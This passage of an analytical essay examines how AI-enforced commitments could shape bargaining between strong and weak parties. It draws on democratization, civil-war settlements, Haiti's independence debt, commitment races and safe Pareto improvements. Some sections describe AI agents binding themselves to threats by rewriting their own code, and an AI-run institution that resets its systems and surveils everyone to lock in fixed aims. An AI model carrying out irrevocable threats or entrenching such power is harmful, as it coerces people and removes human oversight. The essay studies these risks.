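| What the elite offers in a dangerous year | Value to the poor | Do they revolt? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 in each dangerous year, when 20% of years are dangerous | 28 | Yes |
| 10 in each dangerous year, when 60% of years are dangerous | 64 | No |
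| The vote, which the poor use to take 10 every year | 100 | No |
| An enforceable promise of 6.1 every year | 61 | No |

When the threat of revolt is rare, the poor get 10 now and can expect later payments worth only 18, so they revolt unless they get the vote. When the threat is common, the elite has to keep paying, and the poor can rely on that. Acemoglu and Robinson therefore conclude that a well-organised poor majority is less likely to win the vote than a poorly organised one. Germany had by far the largest left-wing party in Europe, and Bismarck gave German workers a welfare state while an oligarchy continued to govern. South Korea and Taiwan redistributed farmland around 1950, when their governments feared communist revolts, and became democracies only much later.

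The table's last row is an inference from the model, which contains no enforcer. The elite gives up power only because the poor don't believe it will pay in quiet years. If an enforcer could guarantee the payments, the elite would need to offer only slightly more than a revolt is worth to the poor. It would keep its power and save 39, and the poor would be 39 worse off than if nobody could enforce the promise. The poor could avoid this by binding themselves to revolt unless they got the vote, but only if they did so before the elite made its offer.

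### Was fear of revolt the real reason?

The inference depends on this account of the franchise. Much of the evidence for the account is that reforms came during or soon after unrest. Riots preceded Britain's 1832 Reform Act, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, said he was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". Rioters filled Hyde Park in 1866, a year before an act that raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Sweden's Conservatives gave way on the franchise in 1918, amid mass protests at home and revolution in Russia and Germany.

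One rival explanation is that elites came to think it unjust to exclude most people from voting. Acemoglu and Robinson accept this for British women, whose votes they did not expect to affect redistribution much. But they point out that Enlightenment ideas had spread across Europe by the early nineteenth century, long before Sweden and Germany became democracies.

Party competition is another possibility. Benjamin Disraeli's Conservatives may have passed the 1867 act to win grateful new voters. The best evidence against this is that the act increased the electorate by 145% in the boroughs but only 45% in the counties, where Conservative support was concentrated. The Conservatives also lost the next election, but this is weak evidence because parties can misjudge voters. Some historians argue instead that the middle class wanted poor voters as allies in taxing the rich, but most middle-class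 politicians in Britain expected to be taxed themselves.

Acemoglu and Robinson think all three probably contributed. To the extent that they did, guaranteed payments would have been a poor substitute for the vote, because a pension doesn't end an exclusion that the elite thinks is unjust or give a party new voters.

### What it took to end civil wars

Peace deals in civil wars combine outside enforcement and power-sharing in different proportions, so they offer a more direct comparison. *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (Walter, 1997) covers 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990. The two sides held formal talks in 17 of them, and in eight they reached a settlement that lasted at least five years. In six wars, an outside power guaranteed both sides' safety while they carried out the deal, and all six ended in a settlement, compared with only two of the other 35.

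Walter argues that enemies in a civil war, unlike separate states, have to give up their own armies to make peace. Once they have disarmed, they can neither enforce the deal nor survive an attack. The two settlements without a guarantee, in Colombia and Yemen, fit this explanation because the rival parties had no organised forces to disband.

Walter looked separately at the 17 wars with talks, in case outside powers had guaranteed deals that were going to succeed anyway. Guarantees still predicted success better than any other factor. Uganda's 1985 accord also suggests that guarantees matter. The two sides had agreed to share posts in the army and the ruling council, but Britain and Canada declined to join a peacekeeping force, and the parties never carried out the terms.

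Walter also found that deals with weaker guarantees had more detailed power-sharing.

| Settlement | Outside guarantee | Share of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Sudan, 1972 | A personal promise from Ethiopia's emperor | A southern regional government with its own tax revenue, and an army command in the south split equally between northerners and southerners |
| Zimbabwe, 1979 | 1,200 Commonwealth troops | One vote for each adult, and a fifth of the lower house for white Rhodesians |
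| Lebanon, 1958 | 14,000 American troops | A four-member cabinet, with two seats for each side |

Strong enforcement may therefore replace some power-sharing. But six cases are too few to be sure, and the strongest guarantees tended to come in less bloody wars, where the two sides may have needed less reassurance.

Walter concludes that a lasting peace needs both outside security guarantees and a share of power, since foreign troops protect people only until they leave. Walter's later book *Committing to Peace* argues that groups carry out a settlement when they have both, with the share of power guaranteed in the first postwar government. Guarantors can also lose power, as Ethiopia's emperor, a guarantor of Sudan's peace settlement, did in 1974. Sudan was at war again by 1983.

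An AI-run enforcer might stay permanently, which would weaken this argument for power-sharing. The strong side could say that the enforcer already protects the weak side's safety and income, so the weak side doesn't need seats in the government.

### What a payment leaves out

The weak side would still have reasons to want those seats. No agreement covers every future case, and whoever holds power decides the cases it leaves out. Acemoglu compares this to the economics of firms, where it matters who owns an asset because contracts are incomplete.

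Myanmar's generals left such a gap in their constitution. *A Theory of Elite-Initiated Democratization, Illustrated With the Case of Myanmar* (Fearon and Francois, 2026) describes how the generals wrote a rule that kept the opposition leader, Aung San Suu Kyi, from becoming president. After her party won the 2015 election, it created a post above the president, "State Counsellor", which the constitution did not expressly forbid. The generals objected but let her take it.

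Reserved seats in parliament protected Myanmar's generals better than the ban on Aung San Suu Kyi's presidency, which covered only what its drafters had imagined. With the seats, the army could also vote against proposals that nobody had foreseen. In 2020 her party proposed 114 constitutional amendments to reduce the army's role, and the generals' 25% of the seats was enough to block all of them.

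Suppose the strong state in the space agreement later dismantles the Moon for materials worth 50. The weak state receives its tenth, which is 5, but its people would have given up 20 to keep the Moon. The enforcer finds no breach, and the weak state is 15 worse off.

With a veto, the weak state could demand at least 20 for its consent. If the two states split the remaining 30 equally, the weak state would get 35. If its people valued the Moon at 60, it would block the dismantling. If the weak state had no veto, the strong state would dismantle the Moon even then, although the loss would exceed the gain. The veto therefore lets the weak state renegotiate when circumstances change, even if the treaty has no revision clause.

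The weak state can spend its own tenth as it likes, but it has no say in how the strong state uses the other nine-tenths. The strong state might fill the sky with advertising or build minds that the weak state thinks nobody should create. A larger payment wouldn't resolve the weak state's objection to those uses.

A small share of the votes may not help either. A state with 10% of the votes on a council can lose every time, much as Bob got no cake from a robot that gave his wishes a weight of 10%. The generals' 25% was enough only because amendments needed more votes than the elected members had. For a weak state, a veto over a few listed matters may be worth more than a small vote on everything. The strong state would want to keep the list short, since the weak state could otherwise hold up harmless projects to extract money.

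### When guarantees make it safer to share power

Enforcement can also encourage a strong party to share power if it has refused to do so for fear of how others would use that power. Suppose a ruling elite takes 40 a year and leaves the citizens 20. Democracy would attract trade and investment, raising the total from 60 to 90. But once the citizens controlled the government, they could cut the elite's income to 15, just enough to deter a coup, so the elite stays in power. If an enforcer could guarantee the elite 45 a year, it would do better by stepping down, and the citizens would receive the other 45 and control the government.

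Fearon and Francois think the critical obstacle to democracy is that citizens cannot make this promise. Departing rulers have often tried to protect themselves by writing the new rules. Albertus and Menaldo report in *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy* that 66% of new democracies between 1800 and 2006 inherited a constitution from a dictatorship. South Africa's settlement gave the outgoing National Party a place in government for five years and protected soldiers, police and civil servants from replacement. Pinochet's constitution in Chile made members of the old elite senators for life.

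These protections seem to have some effect. Albertus and Menaldo (2014), in *Dealing with Dictators*, studied transitions between 1875 and 2004 and found that dictators who left a constitution behind were less likely to face severe punishment. They suggest that a new government obeys such a constitution partly because its opponents struggle to organise, and partly because ignoring one law would encourage people to ignore others.

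Fearon and Francois doubt that a written promise is enough. In their model, the old elite must keep direct control of income that the new government could take only by risking violence. Myanmar's generals kept the department that ran local administration, two business conglomerates, and much of the jade trade, which one estimate valued at $31 billion in 2014, about half of the country's official GDP. This made them willing to allow an elected government, but it also left them strong enough to overthrow it in 2021. If an enforcer had guaranteed their income, they might not have needed to keep the department and the businesses. In that case, guaranteed payments would replace the strong party's share of power and leave more decisions to everyone else.

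The majority can lose a great deal under such guarantees. Albertus and Menaldo report that black South Africans earn on average a sixth as much as white South Africans, and that inequality is higher than at the end of apartheid. They also find that countries tend to rewrite these constitutions when the old elite weakens or dies. An AI enforcer would not age, so it could keep upholding the old elite's privileges for their grandchildren.

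Whether enforcement leads to more or less power-sharing depends on why the strong party has been reluctant to share power. Two great powers might each fear what the other would do with a joint AI, and guarantees could make them more willing to share control of it. A dominant state has much less to fear from a small state's vote. It would probably offer guaranteed payments instead of a vote, unless the small state could insist on more.

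### Enforcing the vote itself

A strong party can also break a promise to let people vote. France introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, then disenfranchised 2.8 million men in 1850. Acemoglu and Robinson nevertheless assume that an elite can't take the vote back. They argue that excluding people becomes harder once political parties have formed, but it might be easy for an elite with AI-run police.

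The parties could therefore include a vote or veto in the terms that the enforcer upholds. This may be easier to enforce than a payment. To check that the weak state received its tenth, an enforcer has to count the harvest and decide what qualifies as a resource, whereas for a veto it mainly has to establish whether the weak state has signed. Treaty-following agents could refuse to start a listed project without that signature. The strong state could still describe a project so that it seemed to fall outside the list, or bribe or threaten the people who sign.

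Without enforcement, formal power can be worth very little. In 1977 Robert Mugabe, then a leader of the rebels fighting white rule in Rhodesia, said he would rather control the army and give his opponents every seat in parliament than hold a majority of the seats while his opponents controlled the army. If a joint enforcer held the decisive force and obeyed the agreed voting rules, the seats would be worth more than the army.

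## Can the same tools enforce threats and rigid demands?

A device that makes promises believable can do the same for threats. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use" for this reason. A state could guarantee its neighbour a yearly payment by putting an AI system in charge of its treasury, with no way to override it. It could also give such a system control of its missiles, to guarantee an attack unless the neighbour paid.

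### How extortion hurts the victim

In extortion, one party commits to causing harm unless another party pays. Suppose a country has resources worth 10, and a rival could launch a cyberattack that would destroy resources worth 8 but leave the rival 1 worse off.

| What happens | Victim gets | Rival gets |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can make binding threats | 10 | 0 |
| The rival makes a binding threat, and the victim pays 7 | 3 | 7 |
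| The rival makes a binding threat, and the victim refuses | 2 | −1 |

Without a commitment device, the victim can ignore the demand, because the rival would lose by attacking after a refusal. If an automated system is certain to attack when the victim refuses, the victim is better off paying any amount below 8. The victim ends up with 3, so it would be better off without binding commitments. Unlike an ordinary deal, a threat works by making the victim's outside option worse.

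The rival also needs a believable promise that payment will prevent the harm, since paying is otherwise pointless. Hammond and colleagues give the example of ransomware, which works better if hackers can commit to restoring the victim's data after payment. A victim whose data are worth 8 will pay at most 4 if it expects a 50% chance of getting them back, but up to 8 if their return is guaranteed. So even an enforcer that upheld only promises could help extorters.

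An enforcer could also make the effects of a threat permanent. The strong state in the space agreement might threaten a cyberattack unless the weak state signed a new treaty cutting its share from 10% to 1%. If the enforcer checked only that both states had signed, it would keep upholding the lower share even after the weak state had learned to defend itself.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that threats could cancel the potentially enormous gains from trade between groups with different values. For example, one group might want pleasant human societies throughout the Milky Way, while another wants as much happiness as possible and doesn't care where. If the second group took all the other galaxies within reach, both could get nearly everything they wanted. Superintelligent AI might make such deals possible by writing contracts that neither group could break.

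The same groups could threaten what others value. In the essay's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gives her resources. Suppose trade would raise the value of the future, by Bob's standards, from 50% to 90% of the best possible. If people like Alice used 2% of all resources to carry out threats, and Bob thought that each 1% spent on cruelty cancelled the good that 20% could do, the value would fall back to 50%.

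This argument is weaker for moral views that don't give harms so much extra weight. But people with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. Forethought hasn't studied the problem in depth. It notes that researchers publish little about threats, partly because they fear encouraging them.

### Threats by the weak

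Weak parties can make threats too. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes a toddler who threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. She had no way to bind herself to do it, but a weak state with a commitment device could bind itself to carry out a similar threat. Suppose it could fill an orbit with debris, causing 5 units of harm to itself and 60 to the strong state. The weak state could demand nearly 60 units to refrain. If the weak state owned only 10 units, the strong state could extort at most 10 from it.

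Wealth therefore makes the strong state a better target, but also lets it pay for better defences. The strong state could destroy the launchers before the weak state finished its device, or bind itself never to pay. Hammond and colleagues compare such a commitment to a government's refusal to negotiate with terrorists, which may sacrifice some lives now and save more later. This policy suits a strong state because it can survive a few attacks, and paying one extorter would encourage others. A weak state with one powerful neighbour might not survive refusing even once.

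Hammond and colleagues suggest restricting the commitments that AI agents may make. A ban on all threats would go too far, because the penalties in a treaty are also threats. Forethought's example suggests a possible test, which is whether the threatened party would prefer that the other had never existed. Bob would prefer that Alice had never existed, but a state that freely signs a treaty usually gains from having a partner, even if the treaty threatens it with penalties. The test works poorly for rivals over territory, who would each prefer the other not to exist.

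They also suggest keeping humans involved in high-stakes decisions, but acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee control. In 2003, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane during the invasion of Iraq, killing both people on board. Its operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it.

Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* describes an arbitrator that would verify commitments without punishing anyone. Parties would support it if they expected to gain from the ability to bind themselves. A weak state that expected mostly to receive threats might prefer no arbitrator.

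### The race to commit first

A threat is useless against a victim that has visibly bound itself never to give in, so the extorter and the victim each want to commit first. Kokotajlo calls this a commitment race. Both would do better to learn more before committing, but each fears that if it waits, it will have to adapt to whatever the other has done.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches how to prevent catastrophic conflict between powerful AI systems, gives the example in its 2026 research agenda of two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource. Because each takes time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either learns of the other's.

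Suppose the resource is worth 100, and a conflict would leave each side with 10.

| | The rival has not locked in | The rival has locked in 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Lock in 60% now | 60 | 10 |
| Wait | 50 | 40 |

A side expects to do better by locking in than by waiting if it thinks there is less than a 25% chance that its rival has already locked in. If both sides put that chance at 20%, each expects, on average, 50 from locking in and 48 from waiting, so both lock in and each gets 10.

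Faster verification would make this accident less likely, because the slower side would see the demand in time and settle for 40. But it would also increase the reward for being quick. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* warns that transparency might make aggressive commitments more attractive by making them more credible.

The two sides could try to solve the problem by making their demands revocable. Each would demand 60% unless it found that the other had made an incompatible demand. The Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that this would be enough. Each side might make its own demand unconditional because it reasons that its rival would demand more if the rival knew it would back down.

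Kokotajlo considers the objection that brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. He replies that an AI system can make a devastating commitment by changing its own code, and that some AI systems may be harder to retaliate against than any human. He is not certain that commitment races will be a serious problem, but thinks the stakes justify more work on them.

### Bargaining before and after commitments are known

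*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) divides bargaining into two phases. Each side eventually commits to a program, a procedure for deciding what to demand and what to do if talks fail. The second phase begins at time T, the first moment when both sides know exactly which program the other has chosen.

Before T, each side can do three things at any moment:

- commit to a program, or to some limits on the program it will choose later;
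- open or close the channels through which it learns about the other's commitments;
- prepare, for example by thinking more or by developing better ways to commit.

After T, the programs bargain. If their demands are compatible, the two sides divide the resource. If not, each side follows its plan for failed talks, which may mean leaving the resource alone or starting a conflict.

In DiGiovanni's example, Alice's program demands everything if it can prove that Bob's program would eventually agree. Otherwise it insists on at least half and fights if the two sides disagree.

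| Bob's program | Result |
|---|---|
| Accepts any offer | Alice takes everything |
| Insists on half and will fight for it | They split the resource evenly |
| Insists on 70% and will fight for it | They fight |

Alice might close her information channel before T if she is still developing a sophisticated program and fears that Bob will lock in a high demand first. If Bob knows she can't see his commitment, he also knows it can't influence her, so he has less reason to make it. The danger is that Bob may close his channel for the same reason. A treaty that gave both sides excellent inspection equipment would not solve this problem unless it also stopped them from switching the equipment off.

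For simplicity, the model assumes that only two parties interact, that they have no private information, and that all their commitments are fully credible. But unlike much of the earlier theory, it doesn't assume that the parties reach an equilibrium, in which each side's strategy is the best response to the other's. In *Taboo "equilibrium"*, DiGiovanni argues that researchers should ask what AI systems would plausibly believe about each other. In the 60% example, both sides acted sensibly given their beliefs, but those beliefs were wrong.

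### Would rational agents reward whoever commits first?

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks commitment races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to commitments. Suppose he and another person are dividing $10, and the other person demands $6. Yudkowsky thinks $5 each is fair, so he would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other person would then get slightly less than $5 on average, so they would gain nothing by demanding $6, however early they committed to it.

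Kokotajlo accepts that truly rational agents would probably handle such cases well, but is less sure that the first very capable AI systems will be rational in this sense. The policy deters a high demand only if the other side expects the policy and can still change the demand. If the other person has already committed to demanding $6, Yudkowsky gets about $3.33 on average, and about one time in six they both get nothing. The other person may also have reasoned as Yudkowsky did, and committed to never accepting less than they consider fair.

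The two sides also need similar ideas of fairness. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each commit to punishing unfair demands. One defines fairness by the Nash bargaining solution, and the other by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the largest gain it could hope for. When they meet years later, they go to war because their definitions differ.

In the race for 10,000 units, the Nash solution gives the weaker side about 1,150 units and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives it about 1,510. If the stronger side insisted on the Nash solution and the weaker side insisted on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, their demands would exceed the total by about 360 units, and they would race.

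Yudkowsky's policy would make this disagreement much less dangerous. The weaker side would need to refuse the favourite's demand only about 5% of the time to make the demand unprofitable. But if the weaker side thought only an even split was fair, it would have to refuse about 71% of the time. So the policy works well for small disagreements about fairness, but less well when a strong party thinks its strength entitles it to more and the weak party disagrees.

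### Replacing the fight with something harmless

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) proposes a way to reduce the damage without settling what is fair. A safe Pareto improvement changes how the parties bargain so that each does at least as well as it would have otherwise, whatever their negotiators decide.

In one example, Aliceland and Bobbesia both want a desert that contains oil. Each appoints a negotiator, who can demand the desert or hold back. By default, both countries raise armies, and they go to war if both negotiators demand the desert. The governments could instead agree to raise no armies and bind their negotiators to treat a clash of demands as if it were still as bad as war.

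| Negotiators' choices | With armies | With the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3 each | 1 each |
| Only Aliceland's demands it | Aliceland 2, Bobbesia 0 | Aliceland 2, Bobbesia 0 |
| Only Bobbesia's demands it | Aliceland 0, Bobbesia 2 | Aliceland 0, Bobbesia 2 |
| Both hold back | 1 each | 1 each |

The negotiators face the same incentives as before, so they should make the same choices. If they clash, the countries are better off than they would have been with armies. Otherwise, nothing changes. The governments don't need to predict how often clashes will happen. Each government's instruction must apply only if the other gives the same one, because a country with an army could easily defeat one without.

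The negotiators must treat a clash as a disaster, or they will take more risks. Suppose the two sides in the 60% example agree that each will receive 40 after a clash instead of 10. If the negotiators act on the true figure, locking in is never worse than waiting and may be better, so both lock in and each gets 40, less than the 50 they could have got from an even split. If they act as though a clash were still worth 10, their demands stay the same, and the agreement's only effect is to make clashes less harmful.

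*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) extends the idea to parties that have beliefs about each other's strategies. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, the paper gives conditions under which each party would choose an improvement that leaves it no worse off than if it gave in completely, which means at least 40 in the 60% example. The center thinks more work is needed on some of these conditions, and on how to stop parties from raising their demands because they expect clashes to be harmless.

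A similar method, called a surrogate goal, can make extortion less destructive. The victim of the cyberattack threat could bind its AI negotiator to treat the deletion of a worthless file as a loss of 8. The rival can then threaten the file instead, at almost no cost to itself. Suppose the victim gives in nine times out of ten, paying 7 each time, and otherwise refuses. Its average loss falls from 7.1 to 6.3, because the attacks after a refusal no longer do harm. The rival also gains slightly, but the victim still pays just as often.

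The Center on Long-Term Risk worries that developers could rule out such methods by accident. For example, they might forbid an AI system from changing its values without human approval, and a war might then kill everyone who could approve the change. Surrogate goals may also work only if a party adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments.

### Commitments that anyone can check afterwards

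It may be hard to prove that a negotiator treats a harmless clash like a war, especially if the negotiator is a person. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) looks for safe Pareto improvements that use only commitments an observer can check by watching what the parties do.

In one example, two countries dispute a sea route that melting ice has opened. Each can claim it by making an announcement or sending its navy. A country that sends its navy while the other only makes an announcement gets 5 points. If each country expects to get 5, they can't agree on a compromise, because no compromise gives both more than 3.5.

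They could instead each write "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper and reveal their choices at the same time. They would already have agreed what to do for each pair of choices. Some of these plans involve lotteries, so the right-hand column shows averages.

| Choices | Acting directly | Using the papers |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose announcement | 2 each | 3.2 each |
| One chooses navy, the other announcement | 5 and 0 | 5 and 2 |
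| Both choose navy | −10 each | −4 each |

Each payoff on the right is 0.6 times the original payoff, plus 2. This doesn't change how the choices compare with each other, so the countries should choose as they would have anyway, and neither can end up worse off. An observer only has to check that they follow the plan.

This method doesn't change what the negotiators want, so a clash still has to be unattractive to them. If both countries write "navy", they go to war half the time. An enforcer would have to hold them to that, even though by then both would prefer to call the war off.

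Sometimes a promise not to use an unfair advantage is enough. Sauerberg and Oesterheld describe Alice, a contract lawyer who can hide loopholes in an agreement with Bob. Bob protects himself by insisting on a simple contract, which is less useful to both. If Alice can credibly promise not to add loopholes, Bob will accept a more flexible contract, and in their example each one's payoff rises by 1, whatever they then demand. A strong state with better AI lawyers could make the same promise to a weak one, but the weak state would need enough skill to recognise a loophole.

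### Why the division does not become fairer

These methods compare each party's result with what it would have got otherwise, even if that was very little. If Aliceland's negotiator usually wins the desert because Bobbesia's is afraid of war, Aliceland will still usually win it under the agreement. A strong party might accept such a method partly because it doesn't have to reduce its demands. The method also protects the weak party from having to reduce its own.

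The sea route example is a partial exception, because the country that backs down gets 2 instead of 0. But the other country still gets 5, and the method doesn't require the loser to gain anything.

The parties may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a version of the desert dispute in which Aliceland would take the desert peacefully after a clash. Bobbesia would prefer this to war, but would rather have the original agreement. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that a party can still benefit by accepting whichever safe improvement the other side proposes.

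Parties in identical positions may naturally choose an improvement that treats them alike, but a strong state and a weak one may have no such obvious choice. The weak state could accept the strong state's proposal and avoid a war, but the strong state might keep everything else the agreement saved.

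## What happens when an enforced deal turns out to be unfair?

Making clashes less harmful does not help a party that has already signed bad terms. In the past, such a party could sometimes stop paying, hide its assets, or wait for its creditor to lose interest. An enforcer good enough to hold a strong state to a generous promise could also hold a weak state to a ruinous one, and the weak state would no longer have these ways out.

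### Haiti's debt for a freedom it had already won

The people France had enslaved in Haiti drove the French out and declared independence in 1804. On 3 July 1825, the French navy arrived in Port-au-Prince with 14 ships and 528 cannons. Five days later, the Haitian government agreed to pay 150 million francs in five instalments. The money was to compensate former colonists for lost property, including the Haitians they had enslaved. In return, King Charles X recognised the government's independence.

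*The Odious Haitian Independence Debt* (Oosterlinck, Panizza and colleagues, 2022) estimates that the sum was nearly 2.8 times Haiti's yearly output of about 54 million francs. It cites an estimate that the government's revenue was about 2.6 million francs a year, less than a tenth of one instalment. Haiti could pay only by borrowing in Paris, where bankers gave it 24 million francs for bonds with a face value of 30 million.

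Haiti paid the first instalment and defaulted on the second. In 1838 France cut the remaining debt from 120 million francs to 60 million, so defaulting saved Haiti more than the whole country had produced in 1825. France also explicitly recognised Haiti as a sovereign state, which the 1825 decree had not done.

This was only a partial escape. Haiti stopped paying again in 1843 and 1867, and resumed each time. According to *When Nations Can't Default*, a history of reparations and sovereign debt, the payments lasted until 1947. Oosterlinck and colleagues put the cost to Haiti's economy at between $3 billion and $50 billion.

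An automated enforcer would have made it harder for Haiti to escape the deal. It would have found a valid signature and a missed payment, and might have seized customs revenue until it had collected the full 120 million. The price of coffee, Haiti's main export, fell by about 75% between 1820 and 1848. Unless the agreement allowed for this, the enforcer would have taken more of the crop as the price fell.

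But an enforcer that had stopped France from threatening to invade would have removed Haiti's main reason to sign. So much depends on whether the enforcer examines how the parties reached a deal before enforcing it.

Redress has been slow. *A Debt of Dishonor* (2022) notes that France has apologised and acknowledged a "moral debt", and discusses whether Haiti also has a legal claim. On 3 December 2026, the French National Assembly voted 134 to 0, with 49 abstentions, for a bill that would create a committee to examine the sums owed to Haiti. The news site HaitiLibre cautions that the bill creates no right to payment and may fail in the Senate.

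### Vouchers sold for very little

People can also accept terrible terms without anyone threatening them. In the 1990s, Russia's government gave all citizens equal numbers of privatisation vouchers, claims to part of the country's wealth. Forethought recounts that most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little. A few insiders ended up with much of the wealth.

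Ignorance was only part of the problem, because a family that knows what its voucher will be worth may still be right to sell it for much less. Suppose the voucher will be worth 100 in ten years, but the family needs 5 to get through the winter and nobody will lend to it. A buyer can then get the voucher for 5.

Weak enforcement helped Haiti because Haiti still held the money it owed and could refuse to pay. It couldn't help these Russian sellers in the same way, because they had already handed over their vouchers and had nothing left to withhold.

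AI enforcement could extend this problem to wealth that people don't own yet. Forethought imagines a government giving every citizen "star credits", tradeable claims to a fraction of the stars it controls. In most common-law countries, people generally can't sign away income from a contract that doesn't exist yet, so a court probably wouldn't uphold a sale of star credits made years in advance, but a private AI enforcer might. The seller might also be unable to recover the loss, since people may no longer be able to rebuild their wealth by working once machines do most jobs.

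### How an institution could last for millions of years

Haiti's creditors had to rely on governments that could change their minds. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, argues that AI could prevent such changes. It assumes AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. With enough investment, such AI could run institutions that pursue fixed aims for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

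**Storing the aims.** A written constitution doesn't show what its drafters would have thought about a case they never imagined. An institution could instead store a whole AI mind that had discussed the aims with the founders in great detail, and consult it about new cases. Computers can preserve such a mind almost perfectly by keeping several copies and correcting any that differ from the majority. If each copy of a digit has a 1% chance of damage between checks, a majority vote among five copies gives the wrong answer only about once in 100,000 checks. Keeping copies in many places would also protect the mind from any local disaster.

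**Correcting drift.** Perfect storage isn't enough, because an AI system that acts in the world has to learn, and learning might change its aims. The institution could take several precautions:

1. It resets most systems often to a version it has already tested.
2. Less experienced systems supervise those that need to remember more.
3. For an important decision, it starts several fresh copies of the original mind and gives each the facts in a different order.
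4. If the copies still disagree, it chooses an option that is safe, even if it isn't the best.

A very cautious institution could also avoid any argument that might change its aims, or even stop philosophical and technological progress altogether.

Past regimes fell to foreign armies, to rebellions, or to their own soldiers and officials. An institution with uncontested military and economic power could build loyal AI systems that far outnumbered everyone else. It wouldn't depend on human supporters, and it would have the resources to watch everyone closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping into space.

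Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue about what is feasible, not what is likely. They assume that developers learn how to give AI systems the intended aims, though only for roughly human-level AI. They also assume that the institution is already dominant, perhaps because most of the world's powers agreed to create it. They consider their arguments about storage and challengers solid. They are less sure about aligning AI systems and preventing drift, and admit that they can't rule out every source of drift. They are most confident about an institution that stays on Earth for millions of years, because it could survive even if it stopped all progress.

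A joint enforcer that could hold any state to its word would come close to being the dominant institution described in *AGI and Lock-in*. The precautions against drift in the enforcer's values would then be a problem for anyone with bad terms, because if it came to believe that a deal was unjust, its supervisors might treat this as a fault and reset it. The founders could avoid this by deciding in advance which changes to allow. The paper suggests that an institution could resist all change except from a few approved sources, such as democratic voting or moral reflection.

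### When both sides expect to win the bet

A deal can also become very one-sided even when nobody was coerced, desperate or badly informed about its terms. This can happen when two parties with different beliefs share an AI. Critch showed that the policy that looks best to both parties shifts weight towards the better forecaster. After each observation, the AI multiplies each side's weight by the probability that side had given to the observation, so the two sides are in effect betting their influence over the AI on their forecasts.

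Suppose North and South start with equal weights in an AI that divides the resources they gather each year. North thinks every harvest has an 80% chance of being large, while South thinks the chance is 20%. If both value resources logarithmically, the AI should give each side a share equal to its current weight. After one large harvest, the ratio of their weights is 0.8 to 0.2, so North gets 80%.

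| Large harvests in a row | North's share | South's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 94.1% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

North and South both have good reason to sign, because each prefers the deal to an even split. For the first year, North believes it has an 80% chance of getting 80% and a 20% chance of getting 20%. It values this as much as a guaranteed share of 0.8^0.8 × 0.2^0.2, or about 61%. South expects small harvests, so it values the deal just as highly.

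If North is right, ten years will typically bring eight large harvests and two small ones, leaving South with about one part in 4,000. But the winner needn't be a better forecaster. If the harvests are as random as coin tosses, both sides are equally wrong, and there is still about a 75% chance that one of them will have less than 6% after ten years.

Critch assumes that each side knows what the other believes and still disagrees. This is a demanding assumption when one side has much better information. If a strong state with better AI is eager to bet on future harvests, the weak state should ask what the strong state knows. Critch suggests that one party might trade some of its weight for the other's information, but leaves open how to arrange this.

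Guaranteeing each side a share of at least 10% would prevent the worst outcomes, but it would also make the deal less valuable by either side's beliefs at signing, especially in later years. The value of the second year's division would fall from a guaranteed 68.8% to 68.3%, and the value of the tenth year's from about 96% to 87%. A side that is confident in its forecasts may therefore resist such a minimum, even though it could turn out to need it.

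### What could the parties write into the agreement?

One safeguard is to let the parties reopen the terms after a set period, as the Antarctic Treaty allowed. However, a review helps the weaker party only if it has something to bargain with by then. Haiti won better terms in 1838 partly because France wanted money that Haiti was withholding. In the space agreement, the weak state has already given up its alliance, so it would have little to withhold.

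The result also depends on what happens if the review fails. If the old terms lapse, the strong state can wait for that to happen and then stop paying. If they continue, the weak state keeps its 10%, but a party with bad terms remains bound by them. A sensible agreement might continue payments to the weaker side while suspending its heaviest obligations.

The parties could also agree to void a deal if it was ill-judged when they signed it. Courts already release people from some contracts because of duress, mistake or extreme unfairness, but not because of poor judgement alone. Forethought suggests broader grounds, perhaps with a future AI model that the parties agree on deciding whether one of them had seriously misjudged the terms, given what that party could have known at the time.

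This test would probably have freed Haiti, because anyone could see the warships. It would be harder to apply to a Russian family that sold its voucher to buy food. It might not help South at all, because losing a bet doesn't prove that the bet was foolish. The judge would need to distinguish a mistake from ordinary regret, and a strong state would try to influence the choice of judge. Voiding a deal can't always restore what a party gave up. The weak state's former allies may not take it back, so it would need compensation as well as release from the deal.

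Caps require less judgement. Forethought gives the example of a rule that no one may commit more than 10% of their eventual claim on future resources, so a person could lose at most a tenth of their claim through bad decisions. A cap of 10% of Haiti's output over the five years of the original schedule would have limited its total payments to about 27 million francs, less than a single instalment.

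But the same cap would block some of the most valuable deals. Two great powers that agree to split future resources evenly each give up half of what they might win. So a cap on what people can sell seems to suit individuals better than rival powers, which need to be able to promise large shares.

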